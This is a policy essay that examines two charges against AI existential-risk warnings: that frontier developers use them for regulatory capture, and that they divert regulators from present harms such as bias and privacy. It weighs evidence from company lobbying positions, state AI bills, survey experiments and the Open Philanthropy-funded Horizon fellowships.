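Another of Yandle's examples shows the limits of the theory. In the early 1990s, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that its profit for one quarter was 81% higher than a year earlier. He did not show that Weyerhaeuser had brought about the restrictions, some of which followed from court decisions, so the case would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture.

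The investor Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI on June 6, 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing to the Senate. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear extinction as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the growth of "too big to fail" banks after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with them. The banks could have grown for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that the law caused their growth.

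Andreessen also stretched the theory by calling some of the Baptists bootleggers, on the grounds that universities and think tanks pay them to study AI risk. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs followed the link Andreessen offered as evidence against Stanford. He found a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, never examined his own motives.

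The essay also ranked risks. Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a "category error", arguing that AI is not alive. He accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would misuse AI, but thought existing criminal law and better defenses were enough. He thus used the accusation to argue for a policy that addressed misuse and ignored loss of control. His firm, a16z, still uses the theory and has cited the "baptists and bootleggers" dynamic as the reason it built a political program to defend start-ups.

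### The accusers and their targets

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up Profits* reports that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Ng supported "thoughtful regulation" but thought licensing would crush innovation. He named no company in these remarks and gave no example of a lobbyist using the argument. Ng complained again about lobbying for regulatory capture in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), a letter about that year's executive order on frontier models.

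Days before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying". He wrote that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI and open-source models would disappear. Meta published open-weight models, so it had an interest in preventing that outcome.

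Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He said governments had to deal with present harms such as bias, with misuse, and with the control of future systems, and should discuss control before the danger was close. His denial addressed his motives but not LeCun's point about effects, since a well-meant law could still make open release impossible.

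In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a reasonable question, but raising it does not show whom a particular rule would benefit.

The most specific accusation came from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, on October 14, 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who, 404 Media reports, had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged AI companies to be open about what they build and to listen to people's concerns. Neither suggestion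 would keep a competitor out of the market.

The second half of Sacks's charge was also overstated. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but the bill had other sponsors and was one of more than a thousand AI bills that state legislatures considered that year.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) stressed Amodei's agreement with Vance about spreading useful applications of AI. These statements may have helped Anthropic politically, but they are poor evidence about whether it wanted to exclude competitors.

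Amodei gave a more relevant answer in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast. Kahn reports that Amodei wrote that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it contains, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and favored smaller ones. On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Baker's account is secondhand, and even if true, it would show what Amodei expected for his company, not that he asked for a law.

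### Who bears the cost depends on the rule

The effect of a rule depends heavily on its design. Suppose three AI developers sell similar services, and complying with a new safety law costs each of them $10 million a year. The burden on each company is its compliance cost divided by its revenue. A universal license would require all three to pay, while the alternative would exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

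| Annual revenue | Universal license | License with an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million, or 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | $10 million, or 2% of revenue | $10 million, or 2% of revenue |
| $50 billion | $10 million, or 0.02% of revenue | $10 million, or 0.02% of revenue |

The universal license burdens the smallest company a thousand times as heavily as the largest. If the smallest company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the license turns its $5 million profit into a $5 million loss. Andreessen and Ng feared this result. With the exemption, the smallest company gains a slight advantage over the other two.

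The exemption also shifts some of the problem to mid-sized companies. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $500 million owes $10 million. At a profit margin of 10%, it needs another $100 million in sales to cover that. An incumbent might therefore still benefit from a rule that exempts the smallest newcomers, because the rule discourages companies from growing into serious rivals. Phasing in the duties as revenue grows would reduce this effect.

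An exemption based on revenue also weakens safety, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a dangerous model and escape most of the duties. Basing the exemption on the model avoids that gap, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold fixed today will eventually cover ordinary models from smaller firms. He would regulate companies instead of models. The state laws on frontier AI combine the two methods.

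Officials can also change a threshold after a law passes. A federal bill in 2026 proposed full licensing only for developers with very large revenues and AI spending. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi relays an early assessment that the bill would not end open-source AI but that the regulator could move the thresholds. This power can help newcomers if officials raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper, and hurt them if officials lower the thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops. That is sensible for safety, but it means exempt developers can't be sure they will stay exempt.

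Revenue exemptions do not resolve the complaint about open-weight models, which also came up in the fight over SB 1047. Exempt start-ups could still lose the models they build on if a law stopped larger companies from publishing them. Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their risks. Whether a law leaves that room depends more on its provisions on liability and control of copies than on who is exempt.

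How much compliance costs matter also depends on how hard it is to enter the market without them. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer claimed that Google and OpenAI had no significant barriers protecting them from competitors. If he was right, leading companies had a strong motive to seek government protection. Vipra and Korinek disagreed. They found that training a leading model is very expensive while serving each additional customer is cheap, which favors a few large producers even without regulation. A $10 million compliance cost adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. For developers well behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition, the same $10 million could decide whether they survive.

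Kahn compared AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite its food safety rules, although chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But developing a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so the comparison cannot show how many frontier developers would survive a licensing system.

### What the companies did

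If existential-risk talk were a strategy to keep out competitors, leading companies should have sought licensing requirements, supported bills that burdened newcomers and resisted exemptions for small firms. Altman's Senate testimony of May 16, 2023, fits the first prediction, because he proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license. But he also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, which doesn't fit a plan to exclude them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was not eager to raise alarm either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June that he was not worried about the arrival of human-level AI, although the company's chief technology officer had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

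Altman reversed his position in May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. This is hard to explain if he had supported licensing to keep competitors out, because DeepSeek's R1 had come out that January and OpenAI had more reason to want protection from open competitors than in 2023. One possible explanation is that Trump had taken office and a request for licensing had little chance of success. In that case, Altman would have been acting opportunistically, but not consistently seeking a barrier to entry.

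By the summer of 2026, Altman had moved back toward supporting official approval. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and enforce compliance by controlling access to frontier models and markets. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from the start, to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition for entering the market. All three proposals targeted a small class of frontier models.

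These proposals fit either view. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to get certified. Yandle's theory suggests that Hassabis's design needs the most watching, because companies that fund a standards body can influence its details. But people who sincerely feared catastrophe would also focus on the most capable models and ask outsiders to test them.

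OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the claim. The bill exempted nearly all small developers. If OpenAI had expected it to hold back rivals, the company would have had reason to support it. A defender of the claim could reply that companies seeking protection from competitors care about a bill's details, and that OpenAI disliked the details of this one. That is possible, but if both support and opposition count as evidence of the same strategy, company positions can't be used to test the claim.

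Anthropic's requests on the same bill were the opposite of what the claim predicts. It asked that the rules apply to modified models only above a minimum cost, which would have spared smaller firms. It also preferred to rely on liability for catastrophes. Yandle wrote that industries cannot easily build cartels around common law, in which courts decide individual claims for harm, and that they prefer uniform federal rules. By that reasoning, Anthropic's support for liability counts against calling it a bootlegger, but its preference for a national standard is consistent with the theory.

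SB 53 provides a clearer test, because most of its duties apply only to large developers. Amodei praised this distinction, telling KQED, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." His concern about being accused suggests that the accusation itself had made exemptions more attractive to Anthropic. The law cannot have protected Anthropic from small start-ups in the way Sacks described, since they are exempt from those duties. But complying cost little for a company of Anthropic's size, and supporting the law may have improved its reputation, so the endorsement does not prove that its motives were unselfish.

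The opponents of SB 53 included groups that represent large companies. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed unless it was amended. In August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane sent Governor Newsom a letter warning against rules that might drive start-ups out of the state, according to AI News. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, but if he had that bill in mind, one of the largest developers was citing the interests of start-ups to argue against rules that mostly exempted them.

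The claim is more plausible when it concerns rivals of similar size. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported national rules for the largest developers, and Amodei wanted "speed limits" on self-improving AI. Their most important competitors include Google, Meta and xAI, none of which would qualify for a small-company exemption. A limit that slowed all of these companies equally could preserve their current positions relative to each other. But if it applied only at the frontier, companies further behind could use the time to catch up. The terms of a limit are therefore better evidence of whether it would protect incumbents than the speeches in its favor.

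None of these efforts had produced a general American license for frontier models by early December 2026, and Trump's June order ruled one out. The entry-barrier claim therefore fails the three-step test for influence as an account of existing federal policy, regardless of what any executive wanted. It is still a reasonable warning about future bills in Congress. There would be strong evidence for it if drafts showed a leading developer asking for lower thresholds, fewer exemptions or special treatment for models already on sale. In their documented requests, Anthropic in California and Microsoft in Brussels mostly asked for narrower coverage.

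### Self-interest and the truth of a warning

Even a company that exaggerates a danger for profit may be right that the danger exists. Andreessen conceded that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that the arguments deserved consideration on their merits. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) separates disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI from disagreement about the benefit companies get from discussing it.

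A speaker's interest does affect how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. If a company would issue a warning with 80% probability whether or not the danger was real, its warning tells the official nothing, and the estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall. Now suppose that an independent scientist would warn with 60% probability if the danger was real and 20% if it was not. After that warning,

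chance that the danger is real = (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

An official who distrusts companies should therefore look for evidence from people who have less to gain. In 1951, more than sixty years before OpenAI was founded, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university professors, have also warned about them.

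Groups that warn about existential risk are not always fully independent of AI developers. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. But the request applied to Anthropic too, and more than 30,000 people signed the letter, most of whom cannot have owned shares in a frontier developer.

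Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. Baker complained that Amodei's statements had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centers, which Anthropic needs. Amodei replied that the public's distrust had other causes. If Baker was right, the warnings harmed Anthropic's business, and nobody has shown whether that harm is larger than the alleged benefit of protection from competitors.

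Reassuring claims about AI risk need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Senate in a written statement that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. His firm invests in companies that would benefit if senators believed him. Ball, who is skeptical of a central AI regulator, wrote in 2025 that researchers still did not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them.

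## The claim that existential-risk talk diverts regulators from present harms

Critics also accuse existential-risk talk of harming people who have no stake in the AI market, such as job applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejects or writers whose books companies used for training without permission. They usually call the talk a distraction. That word covers three claims that need different evidence:

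- Talk of extinction crowds out present harms by taking attention and money that they need.
- It advertises the power of AI and so attracts investment.
- Companies use the language of safety to escape existing laws or head off new ones.

### The case for crowding out

In June 2023, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, dismissed warnings of extinction as a diversion tactic by people who had invested heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). An editorial in *Nature* that month similarly concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

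The AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker co-founded, made the claim about government in 2025, writing that concerns about existential risk had often "eclipsed the long list of material harms" and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. It cited a news article about Rishi Sunak's AI plans in Britain as support. But in the same text, it called President Biden's executive order a bright spot for holding the government accountable for its own use of AI. Biden signed that order in October 2023, the same year that AI Now says existential risk took center stage.

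The complaint is partly about money. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who work on present harms see the existential-risk side as better organized and better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions, while some existential-risk researchers deny any imbalance. Bristow and colleagues also found that the two groups support many of the same policies. Legally required outside audits, for example, could uncover both biased and deceptive models.

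### What alarming headlines did to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

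One group of participants saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Another saw headlines about immediate risks, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, or the impact it would have.

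The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. Crowding out would produce negative numbers.

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, on a scale of 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact, on a scale of 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

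Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. The one drop narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third study. That study's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, so a large drop is unlikely. The headlines did work as warnings, because they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still considered immediate risks more likely.

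These findings may not carry over to officials. A survey participant can give every risk the highest rating, but a committee has limited time, so a hearing on bioweapons can displace one on hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank outcomes, which is closer to what officials do, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also saw a few headlines once, while a legislator may hear from the same advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how institutions set agendas, fund work and regulate.

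Whether officials neglect present harms depends on two quantities:

time for present harms = total time for AI × share given to present harms

Talk of existential risk crowds out attention to present harms only if total attention to AI stays nearly fixed. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, nine of them on present harms. Because of warnings about extinction, it then holds 20 a year, half of them on present harms. A critic of the warnings could truthfully say that the share of hearings on present harms fell from 90% to 50%, and a defender could truthfully say that their number rose from nine to ten.

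Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, believed that talk of existential risk diverted regulators from present harms. In Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he described a common feeling about technology policy: "We get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention."

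### The Horizon fellows in Congress

The investigation concerned Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for developers of advanced AI.

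Open Philanthropy had long concentrated on the threat future AI might pose to human survival, and it had links to companies that a licensing law would cover. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO called the fellowships a conflict of interest and said fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their funders had an interest.

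Lazzaro (2023), summarizing Politico's investigation in *Fortune*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The fellows' placements were not secret, since Politico found many of them on Horizon's website. Critics had a stronger case about the funding behind the placements. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

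Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. However, in a planning document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. He denied that money motivated its funders or grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

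The congressional offices described the fellows' roles as modest. Heinrich's staff said his fellow worked under senior aides, and Young's said his fellow did little on AI. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

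Politico did not trace a bill, an amendment or a dropped proposal on present harms to any fellow. Open Philanthropy openly wanted officials to take catastrophic risks more seriously, and the fellows gave it a channel to them, but there is no evidence that policy would have been different without the fellows. Congress also did not enact licensing.

There is somewhat better evidence that Open Philanthropy's wider network influenced lawmakers' opinions. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from the foundation in 2023, said he had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff members. After he and others testified in September, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already afraid before the hearing.

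It is also doubtful that the network was acting for Anthropic. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He had also once been on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress, but Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

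Researchers could test the fellows' influence by comparing offices that took a Horizon fellow with similar offices that did not, looking at their bills and hearing questions before and after the fellow arrived. They would have to account for the possibility that offices already worried about catastrophic risks are more likely to ask for a fellow. Drafts that recorded who proposed each clause would be better evidence.

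### Legislative records

American states legislated on present harms even when existential-risk talk was loudest, which is evidence against the claim that such talk crowds those harms out. Newsom signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. Of the 131 AI bills that the trade association CCIA counted as becoming state law in 2025, only SB 53 and the RAISE Act are known to deal mainly with catastrophic risk from frontier models, though not all of the remaining laws addressed present harms.

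Swoboda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They noted that Biden's order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs as well as frontier models, and they cited earlier work that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for groups that study it. Their legislative evidence is a handful of examples, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Neither the examples nor the count of state laws can show how many more protections legislators would have passed without the debate about extinction.

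Critics of existential-risk talk have also offered little direct evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable shifts governance toward speculative risks. It compares one text from each of three camps, which can show how the camps describe AI but not what governments did as a result. The paper also credits scholars of present harms with informing the EU's AI Act.

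Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. During the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about people already harmed by faulty and discriminatory AI. The summit's focus on extreme risks may even have brought her speech more attention.

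Present harms did not gain attention when existential risk fell out of favor in Washington and London in 2025, as they should have if the two subjects competed for it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had addressed both, and Britain's AI Safety Institute set aside bias when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. A general turn against regulation explains this better than competition between the two subjects.

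The best evidence that talk of existential risk diverts regulators from present harms comes from Europe. In the EU's Code of Practice, drafters made assessing discrimination optional but kept loss of control compulsory, and the EU then postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI. The drafters' interest in extreme risks may have made discrimination easier to demote, but the documented request to demote it came from Google and Microsoft, not from people warning about extinction.

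### Whether the talk attracts investment

A company that warns about the power of its product is also telling investors that the product is powerful. The *Nature* editorial argued more broadly that fear of AI encourages an arms race between countries, and that the race brings technology companies more investment and weaker regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues break the claim into three questions: whether investment rose alongside talk of existential risk, whether the talk caused the rise, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. Investment did rise. Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that the talk caused this. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and also made people worry about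 how fast AI was advancing. They add that investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

The two trends coincided because of ChatGPT, but talk of existential risk may also have had an effect. If warnings had accounted for only 1% of the funding, that would still have been $252 million in a year. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that people can warn about existential risk without describing an all-powerful machine, for instance when the concern is biological weapons. That is true of the debate as a whole, but investors are more likely to listen to the companies, and Anthropic's forecast of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" works equally well as a warning and as a sales pitch.

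Some evidence suggests that concern about existential risk brought money to frontier developers before ChatGPT existed. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and said his goal of safety came from "the exact same place" as his philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was also for safety work. These funders were worried about the danger rather than won over by an advertisement for the technology. The sums were tiny compared with $25.2 billion, but they went to young companies that had few other backers.

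Investors such as Andreessen, who dismisses the danger, did not need warnings about it to invest. A researcher could separate the effect of warnings on fundraising from that of products by comparing how much developers raised before and after they issued warnings, controlling for new models and revenue. The researcher could also read the presentations that companies gave to investors.

Even if warnings raise money, the money affects regulators only indirectly. A richer company can hire more lobbyists, but it still has to ask them to oppose rules on discrimination or privacy. Showing that warnings attract investment therefore reveals little by itself about how governments rank risks.

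Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies promote talk of future risks to avoid scrutiny. They cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements kept employees from warning regulators about safety risks. But a company can talk openly about extinction while keeping quiet about its own test failures, so the complaint does not settle the question. Their stronger argument is that the strategy would be risky, because frightened officials may regulate more.

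### Using safety to escape the law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use protective technology to keep their activities outside existing laws or to influence new ones. This claim does not depend on distraction or investment. The idea comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the makers of file-sharing networks designed their software to reduce the burden of copyright law.

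One of their cases is a deal that Google and Mastercard made in 2018:

1. Google knew which advertisements people had seen online, and Mastercard had data on what they bought in shops. Together, the records could show whether an advertisement had led to a purchase.
2. Privacy laws generally apply when a company handles information that can identify a person, so exchanging the raw records would have carried legal risk.
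3. The companies encrypted the records and used private set intersection, a method of finding matches between two lists without revealing the rest of either list.
4. Google said that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information. That supports an argument that privacy law does not cover the exchange.
5. Google still learned whether its advertisements worked, which was the commercial purpose of combining the data.

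The encryption did protect people's records, and Yew and Judge say such protection can be real. They report no ruling that accepted the legal argument, so the case shows how an escape could work but not that it succeeded. The case also does not involve existential risk. Companies can use the language of privacy and fairness, which critics of existential-risk talk favor, in the same way.

Google made a similar argument in 2021, when it told the European Commission that developers should prioritize privacy-protecting technologies, and that doing so would make it difficult to comply with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets or to give regulators direct access to them. Such access can help regulators find out whether a model learned from biased data. If lawmakers had accepted the argument, even regulators who cared about discrimination could have lost the means to prove it. The final Act contains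 no explicit exemption for these technologies, though Google got much of the exemption it wanted for open-source software.

Yew and Judge argue that developers present their safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support binding law. In 2023 OpenAI called such testing "nascent". The next year, in a letter about SB 1047, Amodei called its immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", though he cautiously favored the amended bill. Developers can consistently hold both positions, since a test can be good enough to alert a developer and still too unreliable to justify a fine. But poor tests can also be a reason for a stricter law, with wide safety margins until the tests improve.

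Safety terms can also mislead officials about what a company has promised. Anthropic developed a training method called Constitutional AI, in which one AI model checks another's answers against written principles. Yew and Judge cite documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit said that the method "ensures" a model follows its rules and that the system was designed in "compliance" with the method. Anthropic wrote those rules, so a model that follows them does not necessarily comply with the law.

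AI Now makes a related complaint about the American and British safety institutes. It says that most government work on AI safety was voluntary and led by industry, which strengthened officials' ties to the companies. That may have reduced the pressure for new laws, but companies that let the institutes test their models still had to obey existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection.

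AI Now also notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential," then lobbied against SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks, fifteen months later. But if OpenAI had wanted rules on catastrophe instead of rules on discrimination or copyright, it should have welcomed that bill. Its opposition fits better with a wish to avoid binding state rules on any risk.
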